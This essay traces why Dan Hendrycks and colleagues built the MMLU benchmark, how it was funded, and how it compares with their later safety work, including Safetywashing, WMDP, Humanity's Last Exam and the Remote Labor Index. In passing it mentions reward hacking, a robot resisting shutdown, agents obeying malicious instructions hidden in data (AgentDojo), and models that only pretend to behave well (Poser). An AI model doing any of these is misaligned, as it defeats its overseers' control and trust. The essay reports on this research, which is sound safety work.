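The GELU has nothing to do with safety. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he had the idea in the first week of his first internship and wanted to finish a paper "before I get into the safety stuff". By October 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel were describing error detection as an AI safety concern, which supports his account. But the GELU paper shows that he could write for career reasons while already planning to work on safety, so his interest in safety doesn't settle why he wrote any particular paper, including the one on MMLU.

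Some reports say that advice from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, led Dan Hendrycks to AI safety. They cite a Boston Globe interview, Scharfenberg's *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (2023). The claim is second-hand in these reports, and Hendrycks was already a public advocate when he gave the interview. Even if the claim is accurate, it explains why he chose the field, not why he chose to make a 57-subject exam. TIME's 2023 profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, does not explain that either. It refers to his "graduate research on safety", and he made MMLU as a graduate student, but the phrase describes several years of work.

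Steinhardt's interest in AI safety is easier to document. He and five others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which divided the risk of accidents from AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. These included reward hacking, harmful side effects, and failures when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. In 2019 he wrote an overview of technical alignment research.

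He was therefore thinking about such risks well before MMLU, and he was one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers, so he would probably have welcomed a project with a safety purpose. This doesn't show that he proposed MMLU, and he later gave Hendrycks most of the credit for the group's datasets.

### The other five authors

| Author | Work before MMLU with some connection to safety |
|---|---|
| Collin Burns | ETHICS, as joint first author with Hendrycks |
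| Steven Basart | ETHICS, and *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), about unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong |
| Dawn Song | The same two papers, and supervision of Hendrycks's doctorate with Steinhardt |
| Mantas Mazeika | Research with Hendrycks on recognising unfamiliar inputs (2018) |
| Andy Zou | Not an author of ETHICS, but its authors thanked him |

Burns, Basart and Song co-wrote ETHICS, a paper about aligning AI with human values that appeared a month before MMLU, so they were at least comfortable with that aim. The evidence for Mazeika and Zou is weaker. Mazeika's earlier work was on reliability, which is not only a safety concern. Neither he nor Zou co-wrote ETHICS, so Hendrycks's account of moving from ethics to law to every other exam may not describe how they came to the project.

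Hendrycks has described only his own motives, and the other six authors may not have shared them. A student may join a research project for experience or a publication, and a professor may join to support a student's idea. Several of the six later worked at safety organisations, but this is uncertain evidence of their motives in 2020, because working on MMLU may have helped form their interest in safety.

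### Who paid for what?

The ETHICS paper acknowledged four sources of funding, and the MMLU paper acknowledged three of the same four.

| Source | ETHICS | MMLU | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes | No | Writing and checking the ETHICS questions |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship | Yes | Yes | Hendrycks's doctorate |
| National Science Foundation graduate fellowship | Yes | Yes | Hendrycks's doctorate |
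| National Science Foundation Frontier Award | Yes | Yes | The research in general |

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work meant to improve humanity's long-term future, including research on AI risk. In April 2020 it gave Hendrycks $55,000 for "a human value modeling benchmark", which became ETHICS. The grant was restricted to that project and paid for contractors, such as Mechanical Turk workers, to write and check questions. Students collected the MMLU questions from free sources, so there was little need for a similar grant.

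Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, explained his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020). He was "generally excited about benchmarks as a route for progress on AI safety", especially because they can focus researchers' attention on a problem. He saw the grant as a small chance of a large success, because most benchmarks attract little interest but a few become extremely influential. He was more optimistic because Hendrycks had already made several robustness benchmarks.

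Gleave also saw the project's main weakness, writing that predicting moral judgements "does not directly translate to better aligned AI systems" and that researchers might wrongly conclude from high scores that they had solved the problem of teaching machines human values. He expected the project to help mostly by improving understanding of language models' deficiencies and by drawing more of language researchers' attention to human values.

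Gleave's first expected benefit applies to MMLU almost unchanged, since MMLU was also meant to find the shortcomings of language models. The second applies to the law and morality questions but hardly to accounting or astronomy. So at least one safety funder close to Hendrycks already thought of benchmarks as safety work five months before MMLU appeared, which makes it more plausible that Hendrycks thought of MMLU in the same way. But Gleave was assessing a different dataset and giving his own reasons, not Hendrycks's.

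The Open Philanthropy fellowship is better evidence about Hendrycks. In May 2020, the funder chose ten doctoral students from more than 380 applicants and planned to spend about $2.3 million on them over five years, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020). It selected them partly for their interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. According to his profile, Hendrycks aimed to work out the components necessary for safe AI and was constructing tasks to measure how well a model is aligned with human values.

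This description predates MMLU by four months, so the test's later fame cannot have influenced it. But it comes from a funder's announcement, and fellowship applicants have a reason to emphasise their interest in the funder's concerns. The task it mentions also sounds much more like ETHICS than a test of 57 subjects.

The fellowship also did not require every project to be about safety. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research was likely to be most valuable for improving the outcomes of AI progress. One of the ten fellows was working on faster training of neural networks, and another on making machine learning cheaper and easier to use. Hendrycks may have chosen MMLU because he thought it would improve the outcomes of AI progress, but the fellowship left him free to choose it for other reasons.

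The National Science Foundation funds American science generally, and its graduate fellowships support students in many fields. The authors mention no safety condition on either of its awards. Both awards supported ETHICS as well as MMLU, so they don't help distinguish the motives for the two projects.

### Colleagues and classification

Hendrycks and colleagues thanked six people for comments on the MMLU paper. Two of them, Jan Leike and David Krueger, were closely connected with alignment. Leike was the guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Krueger later received $200,000 towards computing for a deep learning and alignment research group at Cambridge, according to the ARM Fund, a grantmaker that focuses on catastrophic risks from AI.

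Two of the other names have a more ordinary explanation. Girish Sastry co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Oyvind Tafjord co-wrote the UnifiedQA paper. GPT-3 and UnifiedQA were the two main models in the MMLU experiments, and anyone testing them would have wanted advice from Sastry and Tafjord. Alex Tamkin studied language models at Stanford and was in the same class of Open Philanthropy fellows as Hendrycks. The sixth, Henry Zhu, had also been thanked in the ETHICS paper.

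The acknowledgements show that alignment researchers read the draft and that the authors valued their opinion, but not what Leike or Krueger said about it. Either could have commented on the paper's significance for alignment or on a minor detail, such as an unclear chart.

CHAI, the Berkeley safety centre, has four ICLR papers on its list, and MMLU is the least like the others. ETHICS is about human values, and the other two are about reward functions (the formulas that tell an AI system what to aim for) and working out what people want from the state of their surroundings. A research centre normally lists whatever its members publish, so the listing is better evidence of who wrote MMLU than of why they made it.

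The preprint's primary category, "Computers and Society", is similarly ambiguous. It covers computer ethics and public policy, which would suit a paper with a safety purpose, but it also covers law and education, which would suit a test made of bar exam questions and school exams whatever the authors' reasons for making it.

These ties also overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) describes Gleave, who recommended the ETHICS grant, as a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on AI safety with CHAI. He and Leike were also co-authors of another paper on CHAI's list. The grant, the listing and the thanks to Leike all reflect Hendrycks's place in a small community of safety researchers, and once we know he belonged to it, each further connection adds little.

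### Why does the paper not mention catastrophe?

In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss long-term safety only in their remarks on aligning future systems with human values. They never mention catastrophic or existential risk from AI.

Perhaps they had no such risk in mind when they made the test. Or perhaps they did, but thought that reviewers at a machine learning conference would not want to read about it. How much the silence matters depends on how likely they were to keep quiet if they had the motive. Let *p* be the probability we gave to the motive before reading the paper, and *q* the chance that authors with this motive would leave it out. Authors without the motive would almost certainly not mention it, so after reading the paper the probability should be

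*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose we start with a 60% probability that the authors had a safety motive. If authors with that motive would leave it out of the paper 90% of the time, its absence lowers the probability only to about 57%. If they would leave it out 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 23%.

There are good reasons to think *q* is high. A paper about a new exam doesn't need a discussion of human extinction, and seven authors had to agree on the text. Hendrycks also seems to have adapted his arguments to his readers. In a 2021 summary for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, he described the purpose of a paper he had written with Steinhardt and two others as making the case for safety to the wider machine learning field. The episode was for people already interested in alignment, and its title instead emphasised the "relevance to x-risk" (existential risk).

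But Hendrycks and colleagues did discuss the subject in ETHICS, which ICLR accepted in the same year as MMLU. ETHICS mentions reward hacking and a robot that prevents people from switching it off, though cautiously. It introduces reward hacking as something about which "some have raised concerns", and one caption refers to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser without explaining that the machine in his story destroys humanity. Five of the MMLU authors were evidently willing to raise such ideas with the same reviewers, at least in a paper about human values.

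The silence is therefore weak evidence that the authors lacked a general concern about catastrophe, and it is especially weak for Hendrycks and Steinhardt. It is stronger evidence against the idea that all seven built MMLU as a warning system for dangerous AI, because authors with that purpose would have had a practical reason to tell readers which scores to worry about.

MMLU includes virology, computer security and security studies. A reader today could mistake these for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers now test whether models can help people make biological weapons or break into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues said they included security studies, which covers weapons of mass destruction, as an "esoteric" topic to find the limits of what models learn in pretraining. Their sample virology question is about heart disease in people with diabetes.

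## Does MMLU meet the standards its authors later set for safety research?

Between 2021 and 2024, Hendrycks and several of his MMLU co-authors described what they thought should count as safety research. By their later standard, a project should make AI systems safer without making them more capable in general. MMLU as a whole does not meet this standard, though the calibration tests in the same paper come close.

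The standards were written after MMLU, so its failure to meet them is weak evidence of what its authors wanted in 2020. But the failure complicates Hendrycks's statement to The Cognitive Revolution that he had focused on safety research ever since his first paper.

### Safety research in 2021

A year after MMLU, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), including Steinhardt, set out research problems for the field in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They focused on cases where more capable models would probably be less safe, or where a problem would otherwise get harder within the decade. They therefore already gave low priority to problems that better models would solve without special effort, but they did not yet ask safety researchers to avoid making models more capable.

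They cited MMLU once, in their section on alignment. They argued that future models that work in legal settings must understand justice, "so models should be taught the law". Hendrycks and his co-authors had made a similar point about law in 2020, and it concerns three of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not cite MMLU in their discussion of unknown capabilities, where it would have fitted well. They argued that people can make models safer "when we know what capabilities they possess", because models often acquire skills that their designers did not plan. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had specifically trained it to. Users of another model found that its pictures improved markedly when their requests included "generated by Unreal Engine", which refers to a program for video game graphics. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups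 scan models for many skills nobody had yet observed, especially those that could create hazards or directly reduce them.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt gave this safety reason for measuring capabilities only a year after MMLU, but they did not cite the test. If it had been their main reason for making MMLU, the paper would have been an obvious place to mention it. The omission may have a mundane explanation, though, and a collection of ordinary exams is not quite what they were proposing.

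### Capabilities externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set a stricter standard. They started from the view that making models more capable can help or harm safety, even when the people doing it mean well. A more capable model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or people lose control of it.

Suppose model A detects 70% of unusual inputs and answers 60% of general questions correctly. A safety researcher wants better detection and could produce either of two new models:

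- Model B detects 80% of unusual inputs and still answers 60% of the questions.
- Model C also detects 80%, but answers 75% of the questions.

Model C's extra general ability is a capabilities externality, a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. B is clearly safer than A, while C might or might not be. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought humanity would eventually need greater capabilities, but they argued that other researchers were already advancing them, so safety researchers should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would.

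They asked researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves a standard indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on the image test ImageNet. A careful researcher would look for a method that improves safety and leaves general ability almost unchanged.

Some popular safety goals do poorly by this standard. People prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy their preferences can make it more intelligent. Making a model more truthful can simply mean making it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers who wanted a clear safety benefit to work on calibration and honesty instead. MMLU measured both accuracy and calibration, but it became famous as a measure of accuracy.

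They also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to assess their own work. They did not cite MMLU or fill out a sheet for it, but four of the yes-or-no questions are easy to answer for the test.

| Question, in short | Answer for MMLU |
|---|---|
| Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Yes, answering questions is one of them |
| Does it help research towards general abilities such as reasoning? | Yes, it gives developers a score to improve |
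| Do general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in people? | Yes, most of the questions resemble exam questions |
| Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Yes, if the authors were right about law and morality |

Each yes counts against a project, although Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that no single answer is decisive. They answered no to all four questions for a well-known method of training image classifiers to withstand attacks.

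They were also strict about their own work. Their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that they and others had adapted to test whether AI agents behave morally, lists a contribution to capabilities research. They had made a widely used software library generate text faster so that they could run the experiments in a reasonable time. By that standard, MMLU must count as a much larger contribution, because AI companies competed on it for years.

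### Testing for safetywashing

The X-Risk Sheet depends on the judgement of whoever fills it out. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) replaced this judgement with a calculation. "Safetywashing" means passing off general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Three of MMLU's authors, Basart, Mazeika and Hendrycks, worked on the paper. Hendrycks had the idea and made the main decisions about how to present it.

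They began with two tables of results, one for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and one for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capabilities benchmarks, among them MMLU and MATH. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

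Next they reduced each row to one number. They used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. A model's capabilities score is then

*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. If all twelve were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ran from −7.56, for a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger model from the French company Mistral.

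Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a single capabilities score can summarize a model's results on all twelve. That score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on proposed safety benchmarks and checked whether the more capable models also scored higher. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings:

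*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on a safety benchmark. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

For comparison, the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. A negative correlation means more capable models do worse.

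### Where MMLU, ETHICS and calibration fall

These are the results for chat models.

| Measure | Correlation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 83.2% | Capabilities score |
| ETHICS | 82.2% | Capabilities score |
| MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventures) | −49.9% | Capabilities score |
| Calibration on MMLU, Brier score | 95.5% | Accuracy |
| Calibration on MMLU, RMS error | 20.1% | Accuracy |

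MMLU's correlation was even higher among base models, at 93.1%. A small part of this is automatic, because MMLU is one of the twelve benchmarks behind the capabilities score. In chat models, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. If eleven benchmarks correlated at that level and a twelfth was unrelated to them, the twelfth's correlation with the equally weighted total of all twelve would be 1/√(11 + 110 × 0.675 + 1), or about 11%. Ren and colleagues never presented MMLU as a safety benchmark, and it is the first example they gave of a capabilities benchmark.

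The ETHICS result is more surprising, since Hendrycks and his co-authors had made that dataset for alignment. Its scores also correlated at 81.6% with the computing used in training, so a developer could apparently raise them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of moral knowledge probably measure general ability and "may be avenues for safetywashing". Two years earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended modelling basic human values to keep capabilities externalities small.

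Hendrycks was candid to include this result, since he could have left his own dataset out. The result weakens the case he and his co-authors made in 2020 for working on law and morality. If models pick up moral knowledge as they grow, safety researchers have less reason to push for it. The negative result for MACHIAVELLI suggests that models do not learn good behaviour as easily as moral knowledge.

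For calibration, the result depends on the formula. The Brier score averages the same squared-error penalty that contests can use to score forecasters. For a group of answers with accuracy *a* and confidence *c*, it comes to:

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is the square of the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence and one that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence are both perfectly calibrated, so each has an RMS calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better, so the Brier score favours the more accurate model.

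Ren and colleagues recommended the RMS error, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used in the MMLU paper four years earlier. Its correlation with accuracy was only 2.5% among base models. So the part of the MMLU paper that came most clearly from Hendrycks's safety research does well in the later analysis.

The method covers only a few dozen openly available models from one period, and correlations may differ in later ones. Some skills, perhaps including legal knowledge, can also matter for safety and still improve with general ability. A high correlation mainly implies that the score will rise anyway, so safety researchers can spend their time on something else.

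### Can MMLU be defended?

By this standard, the hardest part of the 2020 paper to defend is its call for other researchers to raise scores in law and morality. Training models further on law had barely helped, so the obvious alternative was a more capable model, which would also do better in chemistry and accounting. Ren and colleagues later criticised this kind of reasoning as "safety via capabilities".

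One reply is that MMLU measures models without making them more capable. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for require a test like it, because nobody can show that a language model's general ability stayed the same without testing it. The authors have made part of this defence themselves. Ren and colleagues wrote that a benchmark sets up a competition between developers but also gives diagnostic information that can guide policy. They did not say that MMLU was made to provide this information, so that purpose is an inference.

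It is also doubtful that MMLU meets the standard because its authors offered it in 2020 as a target for researchers as well as a measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought good benchmarks "spur large community research efforts", which is a reason to build safety benchmarks but an equally good reason to hesitate over capabilities benchmarks. They applied their standard to tests too, defending Jiminy Cricket partly on the grounds that it reused existing games and so gave developers few new places to practise general skills. That defence is harder to make for MMLU, whose breadth was new.

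Asking people to use MMLU only as a gauge would probably not have worked either. Ren and colleagues found that developers ignore such requests. For example, one bias benchmark included a set of questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a safety measure.

The timing is a better defence, though the authors have not used it for MMLU. They published their standard in 2022, so they could not have been ignoring it in 2020. But the underlying idea was older, and Hendrycks and Mazeika credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a 2002 version. They also thought it reasonable to judge earlier work by the standard, and filled out a sheet for their own 2018 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The authors were therefore not hypocritical in 2020, but the timing does not make MMLU safety research by their later definition.

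A third defence is that in 2020, not knowing what models could do was more dangerous than giving developers another target. Hendrycks and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had comprehensively measured models' knowledge across many real-world fields. The authors made the general argument themselves in 2021, and Steinhardt had talked about the value of measurement in his interview that June. Applying the argument to MMLU is again an inference.

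But the 2021 advice was to concentrate on skills that create or reduce hazards, and knowledge of astronomy does neither. Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected the similar argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study later problems, replying that the rest of the field would advance them anyway. That reply applies less well to writing exams, because in 2020 many more people were improving language models than were testing the breadth of the models' knowledge.

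Hendrycks and Mazeika also thought it too simple to demand that every project reduce risk directly. They counted the awareness and prudence of an organisation's leaders among the indirect influences on safety, and a test that showed leaders how fast models were improving could improve both. This makes the third defence the most persuasive. But the test would help only if someone acted on the scores, and the 2020 paper contains no call to do so.

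Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that among open models the correlation between computing and capability was roughly 95%. If computing matters that much, a popular exam like MMLU may have sped up capabilities only a little. But Hendrycks did not draw this conclusion about MMLU, and Ren and colleagues stressed that benchmarks influence where effort and money go.

### Scores that should stay low

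In March 2024, a large group that included Hendrycks, Basart, Mazeika and Zou released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test on which they wanted models to do badly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented roughly 4,000 questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Like MMLU, the test consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. But experts wrote these questions specially for the test, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

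The authors divided knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level includes textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, which they wanted models to keep. They left out the highest level, information that would directly help someone build a weapon, because publishing it would be dangerous. WMDP covers the middle level, which includes expert virology. They expected a model without this knowledge to also lack much of the more dangerous kind.

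This is why they called the test a proxy. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less conclusive, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into a workable plan.

Li and colleagues also developed a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. It changes the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps that activity close to the original on harmless text. A successful method has to lower the model's WMDP score without reducing its general ability, which they measured with MMLU. MMLU thus became a tool for safety research, though it might itself have a capabilities externality. They have since revised the paper to refer to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, and their goal is still to lower WMDP scores while maintaining performance on MMLU.

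Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores, so that knowing less counted as better, and found correlations with general capability of −87.5% for biology, −86.0% for computer security and −81.1% for chemistry. General capability therefore predicts a model's knowledge of these subjects about as well as it predicts the model's MMLU score. But a developer who simply trains a larger model will get a worse result on WMDP, and cannot present it as progress on safety.

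WMDP seems to reflect a distinction between ordinary and hazardous knowledge that its authors had not drawn in 2020, rather than regret about MMLU. The MMLU paper treated low accuracy as a shortcoming and did not suggest that scores in virology or computer security should stay low. WMDP does not reverse MMLU, since its authors want models to keep their general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues had already proposed the idea behind WMDP in 2021, when they suggested screening models for hazardous capabilities and teaching them to forget any that were found.

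The distinction is hard to apply in borderline cases such as virology. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so it counts toward the score that developers should preserve, but a model does better on WMDP if it lacks expert knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues accepted that much scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses. They suggested giving most people a model with such knowledge removed and letting approved users, such as virology researchers, have the full version.

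Hendrycks's views on law and morality did change, though gradually. In 2020 and 2021, he and his co-authors unconditionally wanted models to learn more law. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika still thought a model that makes moral decisions should keep up with changing laws, but they wanted researchers to pursue this without making models more capable in general. By 2024, he and his co-authors were warning in *Safetywashing* that a high score for moral knowledge might not be a sign of safety. He kept making general exams, though, and two months after the paper appeared he was already working on a harder one, Humanity's Last Exam.

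## What did the authors go on to build, and did measurement keep the same role?

Most of MMLU's authors kept measuring AI models, but they shifted from testing knowledge to testing behavior and the potential for harm. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. Andy Zou co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company, and Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that makes tools for examining AI systems.

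| Organisation | Public start | MMLU authors | What it mainly measures | Earlier aim it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Hendrycks, often with Mazeika and Basart | Expert knowledge, paid work, risky behaviour | Tracking progress and exposing weaknesses |
| Gray Swan AI | July 2024 | Zou | Whether attackers can make a model misbehave | Exposing weaknesses |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Steinhardt | Unexpected behaviour and its causes inside the model | Exposing weaknesses |

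None of the organizations the authors built focuses mainly on forecasting, which Steinhardt took up in 2021, though forecasters can use some of their results. Collin Burns went to work for AI companies, and Dawn Song remained a professor at Berkeley.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its mission, according to its *About us* page, is to "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". Its staff do safety research, train other researchers, advise governments and companies, and run a computing cluster that about 20 research labs use. The Center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists both Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika as authors on recent papers.

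Hendrycks is still executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In June 2026, the center named Devin Kim, who had worked on the Grok models at Elon Musk's xAI, as president. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) also announced a Frontier Security Institute in Washington, which is meant to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

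The Center's best-known publication is a one-sentence statement, unrelated to benchmarks, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". It was released on 30 May 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Song. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described her as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. Her signature is clear evidence that she took the risk seriously in 2023, but not of what she thought in 2020. In the press release, Hendrycks said that society should set up institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard". He did not mention measurement, though it could serve that purpose.

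Benchmarks are a large part of the Center's other work. In March 2024 it opened SafeBench, a competition for new tests of AI safety, with $250,000 in prizes funded by Schmidt Sciences. The judges looked at how clearly each entry assessed safety, how much good it would do if models improved on it, and how easy the results were to evaluate. MMLU would probably have rated poorly on the second criterion, since a developer can raise the score just by making a model more capable.

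The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported in 2025 that nearly 100 teams or individuals had entered and eight had won. One of the three first prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Another went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. Cybench was also one of the five benchmarks in the forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, so the same test can serve both safety researchers and forecasters. A second prize went to Poser, which presents 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model consistently behaves well and the other only pretends to, and the tester must identify which is which using only their internal activity.

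In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety began publishing its own rankings of leading models, with separate rankings for text, vision and risk, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for both text and vision but ninth for safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second for both text and vision and was the safest, with a score of 33.6. Ranking risk separately makes this difference visible, in keeping with *Safetywashing*.

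Two of the six risk tests are directly connected to Hendrycks's earlier work. One measures overconfidence on hard academic questions, much as the MMLU paper did with GPT-3. The other is MACHIAVELLI, the set of text adventures. In 2024 Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that few people used MACHIAVELLI because models were still poor agents, and that he expected it to become relevant later.

But the Risk Index has the same weakness as MMLU's average. A model that scores 10 on five of the tests and 90 on the sixth averages about 23, so it ranks as safer than a model that scores 25 on all six. If the sixth test is about helping people work with dangerous viruses, many readers would prefer the second model.

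Hendrycks also has ties to companies whose products such comparisons affect. He has advised xAI and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he spoke as an adviser on xAI's plan for managing risks. An adviser can improve a company's safety, but he is not a neutral judge of its models, though no xAI model came top in the first published rankings.

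### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the closest thing MMLU has to a successor. Hendrycks described the plan on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in September 2024, just before he opened the exam to contributors. Scale AI paid for the exam.

Copying existing exam questions, as MMLU did, no longer worked because models could answer most questions at that level. Hendrycks said that within about a year and a half his projects had gone from relying on Mechanical Turk workers to graduate students and then to professors. But experts have little time, and a researcher who needs hundreds of virology questions and knows five virologists has to ask each of them for a great many. Hendrycks decided instead to ask a very large number of experts for one or a few questions each.

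He offered them money and authorship. The prizes would total between $500,000 and $1 million, with thousands of dollars for the best questions and hundreds for other good ones. He expected the paper to have more than a thousand authors. To be accepted, a question had to be difficult for both existing models and experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, which appear to be for this contest, organisers from Scale AI and the Center would judge the entries.

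Hendrycks wanted questions from the edge of research, such as a problem a mathematician had encountered in their own work. An MMLU subject typically has several textbooks, so a model may have read the answer many times in different words. A narrow topic in mathematics may have only a few papers, so a model has to work out consequences that nobody has written down. The new exam was meant to test reasoning as well as knowledge.

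He also wanted more questions than GPQA, an earlier test of graduate-level science with about 500. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

For a model that scores 55% on 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4.4 points in either direction, so a tester could easily mistake luck for a real difference between two models. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to 2.2 points. The plan also kept some questions private. If a company trains its model on the public questions, the model should do noticeably worse on the private ones.

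Hendrycks predicted that models would score between zero and 10% at first, and the leading models did score below 10% when the exam came out in early 2025. But the way the questions were selected made low first scores almost certain. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions experts submit, and the organisers keep only the ones it gets wrong. It will then score close to zero on the finished exam. The first scores are a baseline for measuring later progress, but a poor measure of how much human expertise the models lacked.

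Selecting for difficulty can also concentrate mistakes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the exam keeps only those a model gets wrong. A model that can answer 60% of the 950 sound questions fails the other 380, and it is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About 12% of the roughly 430 questions in the exam are then faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions. Checking by other experts is therefore essential, because a question that every model fails may be very hard or may just have a wrong official answer.

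Hendrycks thought this would probably be the last knowledge test AI needed. He said a model that passed would be something like an expert oracle but might not be able to carry out tasks. That limit is the main reason to also have a test like the Remote Labor Index.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Basart and Hendrycks released *Remote Labor Index* with researchers from Scale AI on 30 October 2025. Mazeika was one of its lead authors. *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI agents can do freelance projects that people have been paid to do, in 23 categories of work.

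An agent attempts each project, and evaluators decide whether its finished work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass. This is a firmer comparison with people than MMLU's, because MMLU's expert score was an estimate.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

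Part of the more than sixteenfold increase in a year may come from the all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a project that is nearly good enough. Suppose a typical project has ten equally hard steps, and one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability *r* then passes a share *r*¹⁰ of the projects. A score of 2.5% corresponds to *r* ≈ 0.69, and 41.3% to *r* ≈ 0.92, so the score rises sixteenfold when reliability on each step rises by about a third. Real projects are messier, but the example shows how steady improvement can produce a steep rise in scores, and why a very low first score is weak evidence that a task is far beyond AI.

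Forecasters and policymakers should find the Index more useful than MMLU, because a finished project is much closer to an economic effect than a correct answer about econometrics. But the result doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of remote workers. Many jobs consist of dealing with colleagues and returning to the same problem for months, while a freelance project has a clear end. Also, if the agent can't flag its failed work, someone must check every project for the client, and checking an architectural drawing may require an architect. The MMLU paper raised this same problem of calibration in 2020 for exam answers.

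### Measuring progress in order to limit it

Hendrycks linked measurement to governance most explicitly in 2024, while describing a different test to The Cognitive Revolution. He imagined that the world might want to limit the speed of AI development. Perhaps a hundredfold improvement in a year would be too much to cope with, while threefold or tenfold would be acceptable. He argued that people could enforce such a limit only if they could measure the improvement, even after AI had become smarter than they are.

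An ordinary exam cannot do this, because somebody has to know the answers. Hendrycks was therefore working on computer-generated pattern puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out which shape comes next in a grid. The program builds each puzzle from a rule, so it can mark answers that no person could find.

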